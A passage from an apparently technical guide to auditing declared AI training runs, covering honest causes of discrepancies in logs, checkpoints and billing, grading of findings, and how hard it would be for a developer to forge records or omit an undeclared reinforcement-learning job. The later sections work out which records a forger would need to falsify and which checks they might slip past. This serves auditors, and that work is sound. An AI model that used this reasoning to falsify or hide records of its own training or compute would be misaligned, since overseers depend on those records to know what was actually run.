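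Second-hand figures need even more care. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a fault-handling system called ByteRobust detected over 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, which spent 97 percent of that time training. If all the failures came from one job, it would have failed every three minutes and had about five seconds to recover each time, so the count probably covers more than one job.

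### How much time failures should cost

Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the share of time that a long job should spend on useful training if it rarely waits in a queue:

effective share ≈ (1 − F × (R + I ÷ 2)) ÷ (1 + W ÷ I)

F is the number of failures per day for the whole job, R is the restart time, I is the time between checkpoints and W is the time to write one. The term I ÷ 2 appears because a crash loses half an interval of work on average. At the larger cluster's failure rate, the example run has F = 0.416. With a 15-minute restart, a checkpoint every 14.5 minutes and 20 seconds to write each one, the effective share should be 97 percent. The actual share was 60.4 of 84 hours, or 72 percent. Crashes alone could explain the missing 20.6 hours only if there had been about 55 more of them, each losing about 22 minutes.

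Some honest runs have lost more time than that. OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained in late 2021, needed about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At the reported speed, this would take 34 days on 992 chips, but the run lasted about two months. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job ran for 51.7 to 58.9 percent of that time. BLOOM's developers lost 5 to 10 hours at a time to a software deadlock and full disks, according to *BLOOM* (2022). More recent large runs have lost less time. Llama 3.1 405B spent over 90 percent of its time training, and Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent. An honest run can therefore lose a lot of time, but its records should then show crashes, error messages or repair work.

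### Changes made during the run

Engineers also depart from the configuration on purpose. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team training OPT-175B lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint when the loss rose out of control. They also reduced the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, briefly switched to another optimizer, and installed a newer version of their training software. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team removed more than 100 servers from use. An auditor with only the original configuration would have found repeated contradictions in the log.

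Meta published a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded these events. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* adds that the team abandoned a series of attempts called run 11 for a new series, run 12, and wrote down the reason for each experiment as well as its results. Dated notes like these are much better evidence than an explanation someone gives after an auditor asks.

Llama 3.1 405B needed no such rescues, but its developers changed the batch size twice and adjusted the data mixture several times. They also averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pretrained model, so its weights need not match any single one of them. An auditor who didn't know about the averaging might conclude that someone had trained the model further after the declared run.

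Restarts also split one run into many jobs. Kokolis and colleagues' clusters limit each job to seven days. Staff training the Spanish-led Salamandra models submitted a new job by hand after every interruption and often had to wait for available nodes, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open 65-billion-parameter model whose developers had hardware problems almost every week. They used 60 nodes and kept four spares, so the node list changed when they replaced a failed machine.

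A training run can restart on the same nodes after a failure. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and could resolve 73 percent of failures in a separate study of 256 GPUs. An unchanged node list is therefore weak evidence against a developer's claim that a hardware fault caused the restart.

Published descriptions of honest runs contain plain mistakes too. Lockwood found that descriptions of OPT-175B give its GPU count as either 992 or 1,024 and its training time as either 56 or 63 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions a batch of "8M sequences", which is clearly a mistake for 8 million tokens, since 8 million sequences would be about 66 billion tokens. It also says the learning rate fell to zero over the last 40 million tokens. That would be fewer than three steps at the last stated batch size of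 16 million tokens, so the 40 million figure may be another misprint.

### Faults that leave the loss looking healthy

Some software faults make the records disagree without anyone noticing during the run. The best-documented case is BLOOM, whose developers split most of the model's layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each GPU in a group. These copies should have stayed identical. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, explains that they slowly drifted apart because a bug in the training library capped their gradients on the first GPU only.

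The program reported no error, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found the fault after 10 days while investigating a different problem, and they needed another 9 days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised its loss by 0.014 to 0.047.

A similar fault could mislead an auditor who runs the next batch through a merged checkpoint. The loss might differ from the logged value by far more than the working tolerance of 0.001, even though the checkpoint and the log were both genuine. The auditor could tell whether this fault was the cause by checking the original unmerged files, which would still contain the different copies.

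Jiang and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck to find silent errors in training. It learns rules from programs that work correctly, such as "these copies stay equal", and then checks those rules while another program trains. The researchers reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors based on unusual loss, accuracy or gradient norms found only two. TrainCheck's false-positive rate stayed below 2 percent when it learned from five or six programs.

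The tool missed two errors, both relevant to an auditor. In one, the program miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped early, which a step count could expose. In the other, a fault corrupted the saved checkpoint but not the training. A developer who uses such a tool could give its reports to the auditor, which would help the auditor distinguish a known bug from an excuse invented later.

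### Common discrepancies and their traces

An honest cause usually affects more than one record. The auditor should therefore look for its trace somewhere other than where the discrepancy appeared.

| Discrepancy | Honest cause | Trace in another record | What a missing trace may suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step numbers repeat | Rollback after a crash or a jump in the loss | New job record or restart message; a burst of reading when the checkpoint loads | Someone combined two runs or edited the log |
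| Data position is too far ahead | Engineers skipped batches | The skip in the launch command; a gap of whole batches | Other data or undeclared steps |
| Learning rate leaves its schedule | An engineer changed it by hand | A dated note or new launch command; a matching change in how far the weights move | The configuration or log belongs to another run |
| One run has several names | A restart created a new job or tracker run | The new run loads the old run's checkpoint and continues from its step | A separate run, perhaps with different starting weights |
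| Log rows are missing | The tracker or network failed | Checkpoints at the usual times; a normal rise in the optimizer counter | Deleted rows, or other work during the gap |
| Events appear in the wrong order | Wrong clock or time zone | The same shift in every event from that machine | Edited time stamps |
| Checkpoints are missing | Staff deleted them to save space | Deletion records, or a regular pattern in what remains | Removal of files that would fail a test |
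| Final weights match no checkpoint | The developer averaged several | The auditor can calculate the same average | Further training |
| Checkpoint loss differs from the log | A fault in saving or merging | Corrupted or conflicting copies in the original files | A false log or substituted weights |

Teams delete checkpoints especially often because they are so large. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists the size of each full BLOOM checkpoint as 2.3 terabytes. The training program saved one every three hours for about three and a half months, so keeping them all would have required almost 2 petabytes.

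A missing trace is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the explanation for a discrepancy is false. On Kokolis and colleagues' larger cluster, 57 percent of failures in the connection between a GPU and its server did not produce the expected GPU error code. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the developers' cloud provider gave them a new, anonymised set of nodes at every restart, so they couldn't keep a history of faulty machines.

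### Following up a discrepancy

The auditor can separate an honest explanation from a convenient one by testing what else it implies:

1. Before opening the records, write down the tolerance for every check and the reason for it.
2. When a check fails, repeat the calculation and look for mistakes in units, time zones and exports.
3. Ask the developer what happened during the period, without revealing which records conflict.
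4. Write down what else would be true if the answer were correct, and what would be true if the developer had broken the declaration.
5. Check these predictions in files whose hashes the auditor already has, or in records that someone else controls.
6. Accept the explanation only for the steps, hours or files that the evidence covers.

The first step prevents the auditor from widening a tolerance to excuse a friendly developer or narrowing it to catch an unpopular one. The third step makes it harder for a developer to tailor an explanation to the discrepancy. If the auditor reveals that the scheduler shows 84 hours and the log only 60, the developer can make up a story that accounts for the missing 24.

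Withholding details of a discrepancy can be unfair to honest engineers, who may need them to find the cause. The auditor can disclose the details in stages, first the dates, then the size of the gap, then the records involved. Engineers may also give the wrong cause in good faith. Kokolis and colleagues describe cases in which chips stop after waiting several minutes for the others. The network may seem to be at fault when one program was stuck loading data. Giving an incorrect diagnosis is therefore much less serious than giving times or quantities that other records contradict.

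### The example run's missing 20.6 hours

Suppose the auditor of the example run asks for a list of everything that ran on the 64 nodes while the run's two jobs held them. The developer replies that engineers spent the 10,500 unexplained GPU-hours on evaluation and debugging.

The overhead allowance already includes one minute for each of the 50 declared evaluations. Evaluation alone could explain the missing time only if there were about 1,230 more tests of the same length, or if each of the 50 lasted 25 minutes longer. The pauses in the log are too short for the second explanation. Kokolis and colleagues report that over 40 percent of the jobs on their larger cluster used a single GPU, for development or evaluation, so the auditor should also ask why these tests needed 512 GPUs.

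Suppose the time stamps place the whole gap after step 250,000, when the second job held its nodes for another 20.6 hours. That is also when a developer could have trained the finished model on agent tasks. The two possibilities would normally leave different traces:

| Evidence | Evaluation and debugging | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programs launched in the job | Many short ones, some ending in errors | One or a few long ones |
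| New files | Test scores and error messages | New weights or full checkpoints |
| Data read | Test sets and existing checkpoints | Agent tasks and scoring code |
| Power use | Irregular, with long idle periods | Sustained activity for hours |
| Released model | Same as the final checkpoint | Different, if the developer released the result |

The auditor can list the programs by repeating the Slurm export without the "allocations" option. The list may still be incomplete, because an engineer can start a program on a node without using Slurm's launch command. An auditor could also mistake new files from server tests for signs of undeclared training, although the tests would use existing text and far fewer nodes. The developers of Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, for example, tested suspect servers by repeating exactly the same training steps on one server at a time and comparing the checkpoints.

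Suppose the records confirm 11 hours of debugging and 2.5 hours of evaluation, which account for about 6,900 GPU-hours and leave 3,600 unexplained. That is less than half of the earlier rough estimate for an R1-style training stage, but enough for about 200 of the small reinforcement learning jobs mentioned in the section on throughput. The explanation was largely true, but the auditor still can't confirm the claim "pretraining only" for the remaining 3,600 GPU-hours.

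If the storage records show a new 14-gigabyte file of weights nine hours after the last declared step, the auditor should compare it with the final checkpoint. If the weights differ, they would contradict the developer's account, and the auditor should ask for the code and data that produced them.

### How many false alarms to expect

A long audit will probably include some false alarms even if every tolerance is strict. If an audit has n independent checks and each wrongly fails an honest run with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

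P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an auditor ran 40 checks, each with a 1 percent error rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in 33 percent of audits of honest developers (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Two or more false alarms would occur in 6 percent of these audits, and three or more in under 1 percent. If the auditor ran the next-batch test on all 250 eligible checkpoints with the same error rate, at least one checkpoint would fail in 92 percent of such audits.

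The auditor could reduce the overall risk to 1 percent by loosening the tolerances until each of the 40 checks had an error rate of 0.025 percent, but the looser checks would miss more false declarations. Keeping the original tolerances and repeating any failed check on different data is usually better. If the second test is independent and has the same error rate, only 0.4 percent of honest audits would fail the same check twice by chance.

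This matters most when false declarations are rare. Suppose 5 percent of developers make a false declaration and the checks catch 80 percent of them. With a 33 percent false-alarm rate, only about 11 percent of developers with at least one alarm would have made a false declaration. If every real violation also failed the repeat test, that share would rise to 91 percent.

These figures cover only random errors. A software bug or a manually changed setting will make the second test fail as reliably as the first, so the auditor still has to look for an explanation. The checks are also rarely independent. One wrong time zone could make the checks on job durations, checkpoint dates and the order of events all fail, and the auditor should count that as one problem.

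### Grading and wording the findings

A simple pass or fail would put an unexplained hour in the same category as a forged log. These grades keep them apart:

| Grade | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The records agree within the tolerance |
| Explained | They disagree, but other evidence confirms the cause and its size |
| Plausible | An explanation fits, but the auditor can't confirm it |
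| Unexplained | No explanation covers the discrepancy |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence conflicts with the declaration or the explanation |
| Not tested | The necessary records are missing or the auditor had no access |

The auditor should grade each part of a discrepancy separately. In the example run, 6,900 GPU-hours would be "explained" and 3,600 "unexplained". Even a grade of "contradicted" doesn't imply intent to deceive, because a developer can make a false statement by mistake. The report should leave out words like "concealed" unless the auditor has evidence of intent, such as a written request to alter a log.

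Each finding should give the records, the amount, the tolerance, the developer's explanation and the evidence that the auditor used to test it. It should also state how much undeclared work the discrepancy could hide. For the example run, the auditor could write:

The two jobs held 43,008 GPU-hours. Logged training and normal overhead account for about 32,500, and other records confirm that debugging and evaluation used another 6,900. About 3,600 GPU-hours, or 8 percent, remain unexplained. We found no record of reinforcement learning in this period, but the unexplained hours would be enough for a small amount of it.

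The report should also list the checks that passed and state how many false alarms the auditor expected. A reader who sees one failed check needs to know how many checks the auditor ran.

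## How many records a forger must keep consistent

An honest mistake usually leaves traces that an auditor can follow. A developer who deliberately makes a false declaration would try to make the records agree, so the auditor also needs to know how hard that would be. The number of constraints is a better measure of this than the number of files, because 10,000 log rows from one program may be easier to falsify than a single figure on a cloud provider's bill. A constraint here is a value that a false record has to match and that the developer can't simply rewrite.

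### Records that contain or imply each quantity

For each of the example run's main quantities, some records contain the value, others let the auditor work it out, and still others only copy it.

| Quantity | Records that contain it | Records that imply it | Copies that add no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: 250,000 | Log rows, optimizer counter | Number of checkpoints, data position | Step numbers in file names |
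| Batch: 1,024 sequences | Configuration | Data position ÷ steps, noise in the loss | Configuration saved in the tracker and checkpoints |
| Step time: 0.87 seconds | Log | Time between checkpoints, rhythm of power use | Tokens per second, calculated from the step time |
| Chips: 512 | Scheduler's node list | Provider's bill, implied MFU | Node list printed in the job's log |
| Time: 60.4 hours of training steps within 84 hours of job time | Log's time stamps for the steps, scheduler's start and end times for the jobs | Provider's bill, for the job time | Elapsed seconds in the scheduler's accounts |
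| Learning rate: peak of 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Configuration | Loss curve, distance the weights move | Logged learning rate |
| Loss: one value per step | Log | Checkpoints run on the next batch | Running averages and charts |
| Weights: 7 billion | Checkpoints | Replay from an earlier checkpoint | Uploaded files with the same hash |

The equations that connect these records also constrain a forger less than they seem to. Given the number of steps, batch size and step time, five equations determine the tokens, data position, number of checkpoints, optimizer counter and hours of training. If the developer's staff can edit all eight values, the equations will expose mistakes and careless changes, but a thorough forger could satisfy them all. An equation constrains such a forger when at least one of its values comes from a record that the developer doesn't control.

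### A false claim of 50,000 steps

Suppose the developer declares 250,000 steps, but the program stopped after step 200,000, just before the planned decay of the learning rate. The jobs kept their nodes, and the 512 chips spent the 12.1 hours that the missing steps would have taken on something else. That is about 6,200 GPU-hours. If nobody edited any records, these entries would contradict the declaration:

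| Record | Contradicting entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker log | Missing rows | 50,000 |
| Tracker log | Missing evaluations, at one every 5,000 steps | 10 |
| Checkpoints | Missing files for steps 201,000 to 250,000 | 50 |
| Last real checkpoint | Step number, optimizer counter, schedule position, data position | 4 |
| Storage listing | Missing file names | 50 |
| Released model | Loss about 0.08 higher than after a full decay | 1 |
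| Configuration | None, because it contains the planned number of steps | 0 |
| Scheduler and billing | None, because the jobs held the same nodes for the same time | 0 |

The forger must keep 50,115 entries consistent, but most are text or numbers that the developer's staff could write. The main constraint is the weights, because the developer has no genuine checkpoints from the last 50,000 steps and the released model never went through the decay.

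Some records support the false declaration. The configuration gives 250,000 steps, as do its copies in the tracker and in the 201 saved checkpoints. An auditor who counted files would find 203 that match, but all of them repeat one number that an engineer typed before the run.

If the developer had released the nodes early, a cloud provider's bill would also limit the claimed run to the 48.3 hours that the 200,000 real steps took. Fitting 250,000 steps into that time would require 0.70 seconds a step and an MFU of 50 percent. That MFU is at the top of the ordinary range, so an auditor couldn't reject the claim using the bill alone. A timed test on the same cluster would show that steps really take 0.87 seconds.

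### Ranking records by control and cost

Records differ in who can change them and in what a convincing false version would require. The ranking below runs from the easiest to falsify to the hardest. It is based on reasoning about access, since nobody has measured how hard training records are to falsify.

| Records | Who could change them | What a false version requires |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, tracker log, checkpoint labels | The people who trained the model | Write access and working time |
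| Scheduler accounts and storage records on the developer's cluster | Cluster administrators | Help from a colleague |
| Billing from a cloud provider, creation times on a hosted tracker, a utility's meter readings | Another company | Help from a second party |
| Checkpoints that survive replay | Anyone with write access, but the replay would expose a crude change | Computation, about 124 GPU-hours for every 1,000 steps |
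| Hashes that the auditor received during the run | Nobody, once the auditor has them | False data at the time of recording |

A record's row depends on the company as well as the type of record. If the developer owns the cloud provider, the bill belongs in the second row. In a small team, the same engineer may train the model and run the cluster, which puts the scheduler accounts in the first row.

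Investigators of computer crime face a similar problem. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) proposes a framework for assessing how well different digital traces resist manipulation. It notes that earlier research on timelines focused more on simplifying them than on tampering.

### Casey's certainty scale

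An older scale, from *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002), uses seven levels to rate records from computer networks by how well protected and how independent they are. The last column applies these levels to the example run.

| Level | Casey's description | His wording for reports | Possible equivalent in a training audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect | A log that implies an MFU above 100 percent |
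| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain | A log with missing rows or signs of editing |
| C2 | One source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain | The tracker log alone |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible | Scheduler accounts alone |
| C4 | Protected, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable | A log and scheduler accounts that agree and have separate administrators |
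| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain | A provider's bill that agrees with sealed checkpoints |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain | None |

Casey considered C6 inconceivable at the time. He placed ordinary system messages at C2 because any user of the machine could insert a false one with any date. Unix login records reached C3 because changing them required administrator access. A cryptographically signed entry could reach C4, but it would fall to C1 if there were signs that someone had compromised the log.

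On this scale, the independence of the records matters as much as their agreement. If one person administers both the tracker and the scheduler, a match between their records doesn't raise the evidence from C2 to C4.

In a 1995 murder case described by Casey, the suspect said he had been at work, and his alibi depended largely on when someone had last configured a network device. The device had no clock, so it took the time from a Macintosh that the suspect controlled. That computer also held the only log of the change. Investigators thought he had fabricated the time several days after the crime, but they hadn't collected the Macintosh in their first search and couldn't settle the question. Casey rated the recorded time C2. The court could not confirm the alibi and convicted the suspect.

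A tracker on the developer's own server has the same weakness, because the developer controls both the clock and the only copy of the log. The case also shows why an auditor should collect the source system's records early, along with the exports.

A second record can also clear someone. In a harassment case, the system failed to record the main suspect's logout, so the login record suggested that he had been connected for more than five days. A separate record of running programs showed none under his account at the relevant time and pointed to another user.

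Casey's levels rate data, so a high rating doesn't make a conclusion drawn from the data correct. In his example, several independent sources may show the same internet address even though the person responsible was connecting through it from somewhere else. In a training audit, the scheduler records, the bill and a power meter could all indicate that 512 chips were in use for the 60.4 hours of declared training without showing whether the chips were pretraining a model.

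The scale is a rule of thumb. Casey proposed it because calculating the uncertainty of a log entry was usually too difficult, and he gave no error rates for the levels. An auditor can use it to describe the quality of evidence but can't turn C4 into a percentage. *A Digital Evidence Certainty Descriptors (DECDs) for digital forensics* (2019) argues that investigators should describe when uncertainty exists and in what form, instead of trying to quantify it. Casey's lecture slides, *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025), recommend comparing how well the evidence fits different possible causes.

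### Independent and dependent checks

The formula used earlier for false alarms also shows the value of independence. If each of m independent checks catches a false declaration with probability q, the chance that at least one catches it is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Suppose each check has a 30 percent chance. This is an invented figure, since nobody knows the real rates.

| Independent checks | Chance of detection |
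|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 8 | 94% |

Eight independent checks would therefore catch the falsehood 94 percent of the time. Comparing eight tables exported from one database would catch it only 30 percent of the time, the same as a single check, because if someone had changed the database before the export, all eight tables would contain the same false value.

Most real audits probably fall between these extremes. If it is equally likely that one administrator controlled all eight sources or that the sources were fully independent, the chance of detection would be the average of 30 and 94 percent, or 62 percent.

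Before using the formula, the auditor should group the records by who could change them. On a developer-owned cluster, the developer's employees could change the configuration, log, scheduler accounts, storage records and internal bills, so a cautious auditor would treat these as one group. Replayed checkpoints could form a second group and readings from the electricity company a third. If each group gave a 30 percent chance of detection, the three together would give a 66 percent chance, however many files the developer supplied.

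Checks can also depend on each other through the auditor's calculations. The estimates of MFU, training hours and tokens per second all use the logged step time, so falsifying that column would affect all three.

Financial auditors prefer independent sources too. PakAccountants' *ISA 500* lists the general rules of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Under these rules, which allow exceptions, evidence is more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the organization, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if the organization has effective controls over how it prepares and maintains the information. Documents are also more reliable than spoken statements.

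ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from the Kenyan accountancy institute, adds that several consistent sources together provide more assurance than any one of them alone. If the sources contradict each other, each remains in doubt until the auditor resolves the inconsistency. The manual also says that cost and difficulty alone are not valid reasons for leaving out a necessary procedure. If the conclusion depends on a replay, an auditor could therefore not skip it just because it takes a lot of GPU-hours.

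The preference for outside sources suits training runs well when a developer rents its chips, because the auditor can ask the provider for the bill. It helps less when the developer owns the cluster, since few outsiders have any record of what the chips did. The preference for documents suits training runs poorly, because a short script can write a convincing log, while an engineer might find it harder to give a false account in an interview with detailed follow-up questions.

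ISA 500 also has a narrower category for outside information. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the version that Ireland's audit regulator publishes, limits the term "external information source" to providers of information suitable for a broad range of users. Nvidia's published peak rate for the H100 would qualify, but a cloud provider's bill for one customer would not, even though it comes from outside the company. This matters to an auditor because nobody prepared the published rate with this declaration in mind.

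The IAASB, the international board that issues the standard, released a draft revision on 5 August 2026 (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

### Experiments with tampered evidence

*Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018) tested how often people can falsify digital evidence without detection. Graduate students received a copy of a computer's disk and had to make it look as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures. The students then examined a mixture of forged and genuine disks. They detected all six forgeries in the first round, and detecting a forgery always took less time than making it.

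*Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) repeated the experiment with copies of a computer's working memory, asking students to plant traces of a connection to an illegal server. Forging took the students an average of 927 minutes, and correctly identifying a forgery took 375 minutes. Professionals at a conference later examined a larger set. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) reversed the original experiment's task by asking students to remove traces of a website visit.

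| Experiment | Analysts | Forgeries detected | Genuine copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding browser traces, 2018 | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Adding memory traces, 2020 | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Adding memory traces, 2020 | 5 professional teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Removing browser traces, first attempt, 2022 | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Removing browser traces, second attempt, 2022 | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
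| Removing browser traces, 2022 | 14 professional teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Inconsistencies exposed many of the forgeries. In one memory image, the forger had changed the times in the list of typed commands but not the start time of the related program. In another, the forger had swapped the port numbers at the two ends of a network connection. Schneider and colleagues compare tampering with metadata (data about files and events, such as time stamps) to a game of cat and mouse, in which each correction creates another inconsistency. They suggest that a perfect forgery may be impossible when metadata is involved. The two most successful professional teams in their last experiment disagreed about whether anyone could produce one.

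Freiling and Hösch also report that a consistent forgery took more effort when the forger had less control over the evidence. In a second round of the 2018 experiment, students could change the disk only by supplying a program for the researchers to run. Hösch's talk on the experiment, *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, adds that these forgeries were easier to analyse. These results support the ranking by control, although only six students completed the second round.

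The same talk includes a warning about false alarms. One student spent a long time on a genuine disk and declared it a forgery because a log showed that the computer had stopped synchronizing its clock. The researchers never found out why it had stopped, but the cause was not tampering. Another student had deleted log files from a forged disk. The tampering was obvious but hard to prove, so the analyst spent longer on that disk than on any other case.

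These results apply only partly to training audits. The forgers were mostly students with a few hours or days, while a developer might have months and the engineers who built the system. Hosch acknowledged that full control over a disk might be realistic only in high-profile cases involving attackers such as secret services, but a developer that owns its cluster already has such control. Effort may also matter, since the two students whose memory forgeries went undetected in the student test had spent more time on them than the other students had.

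The analysts also had much more to examine than many auditors would. A disk image contains thousands of files that a forger can overlook, but an auditor may receive only an export with 15 columns. An auditor could recover some of this advantage by requesting complete system logs and database copies for a few short periods, chosen after the developer has handed over the hashes.

The detection rates are too uncertain to use in the probability formula. Schneider and colleagues found that some professional teams guessed under time pressure and that the students interpreted the first removal task in different ways. The researchers recommend small, careful studies of how people create and detect forgeries rather than attempts to measure a general success rate.

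### Whether forging everything costs as much as training

If the auditor can replay every interval exactly, a forger would need as much computation as honest training to keep every record of the 50,000 missing steps consistent. Each of the 50 missing checkpoints would have to follow from the one before, so the developer would have to actually run the missing steps. That would take the same 6,200 GPU-hours as training.

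The argument is weaker if the auditor replays only a sample. If 50 of the 250 intervals are false, replaying 10 random intervals has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. The developer would still have a 10 percent chance of avoiding detection without computing any of the missing steps.

It also assumes that passing a replay takes at least as much compute as training, which Nguyen and colleagues note proved false for Proof-of-Learning. Any tolerance for rounding lets some weights pass that honest training didn't produce. Exact replay would reject those weights, but few developers train in a way that permits it.

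Missing checkpoints, which are common in honest runs, weaken the argument further, because an auditor can't replay an interval without its starting checkpoint. If the developer had kept only every tenth checkpoint, the auditor would expect five from the last 50,000 steps. The auditor and developer should therefore agree on a retention rule before the run starts. For a past run, a missing checkpoint should count as untested.

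The cost would also do little to deter someone from forging a run of this size. At the $2 a GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its training, the 50,000 steps would cost about $12,400, and all 250,000 would cost about $62,000. A developer that wanted to save computation would gain nothing from a forgery that used as much as training. But a developer that wanted to hide reinforcement learning might be willing to pay for extra training if it made the declaration believable.

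Finally, the need for computation makes forgery harder only for the records that the computation produces. The scheduler accounts, configuration and repair tickets are text, and changing them takes about the same effort whether the run used 500 chips or 50,000.

### Misdescribing a run and leaving one out

Leaving a run out requires different changes. In the first section's example of an incomplete declaration, the developer trained for all 250,000 steps as stated and then used the final checkpoint in an undeclared reinforcement learning job. The table compares this omission with the 50,000 steps that never ran:

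| Record | 50,000 steps that never ran | Later job left out |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run's log | 50,000 rows missing or false | Correct |
| Declared run's checkpoints | 50 missing or false | Correct |
| Scheduler accounts | Correct | One job missing |
| List of tracker runs | Correct | One run missing, if the job used the tracker |
| Storage listing | 50 file names missing or false | One folder missing |
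| Cloud provider's bill | Correct | Total higher than the declared jobs explain |
| Released model | Loss too high | Weights differ from the final declared checkpoint |

To misdescribe the run, the developer has to produce false values that fit the surrounding data. Omitting a separate set of records may not require this, because the values that remain are true.

Eight checks on the declared run would have essentially no chance of catching an omitted job, instead of a 94 percent chance. Only checks that extend beyond that run could catch it. If the auditor examined the provider's total, the complete storage listing and the released model, and each check had an independent 30 percent chance of catching the job, the overall chance would be 66 percent.

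The tampering experiments also suggest that people overlook removed evidence more often than added evidence. Across all rows of the table, analysts detected 89 of 107 forgeries with added traces (83 percent) and 73 of 106 with removed traces (69 percent). The tasks and participants differed too much for a firm comparison. The difference could be larger for the records of a training run, because leaving a whole job out of the files handed over is easier than removing traces from a disk the analyst will examine.

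Omitting a job can leave a gap, because Slurm normally numbers jobs in sequence. A number missing from a list of every job would be worth asking about, and Casey gives missing log entries as an example of C1 evidence. But administrators also delete old accounting data to save space, and a default Slurm export leaves out other users' jobs. Comparing the released model with the final checkpoint is a stronger test, but it works only if the developer releases the model it trained in the undeclared job. A company that used the agent internally could give the auditor the genuine final checkpoint.

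How much the developer would have to change depends largely on what the auditor requests. If the auditor asks only for the declared run's records, leaving out the later job requires no false entry. If the auditor asks for every job on the cluster, the developer would have to remove the job from the scheduler accounts and the storage listing, and explain the GPU-hours it used. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting has this wider scope. If the developer rents its chips and the auditor gets the totals directly from the provider, the developer would also need the provider's help.
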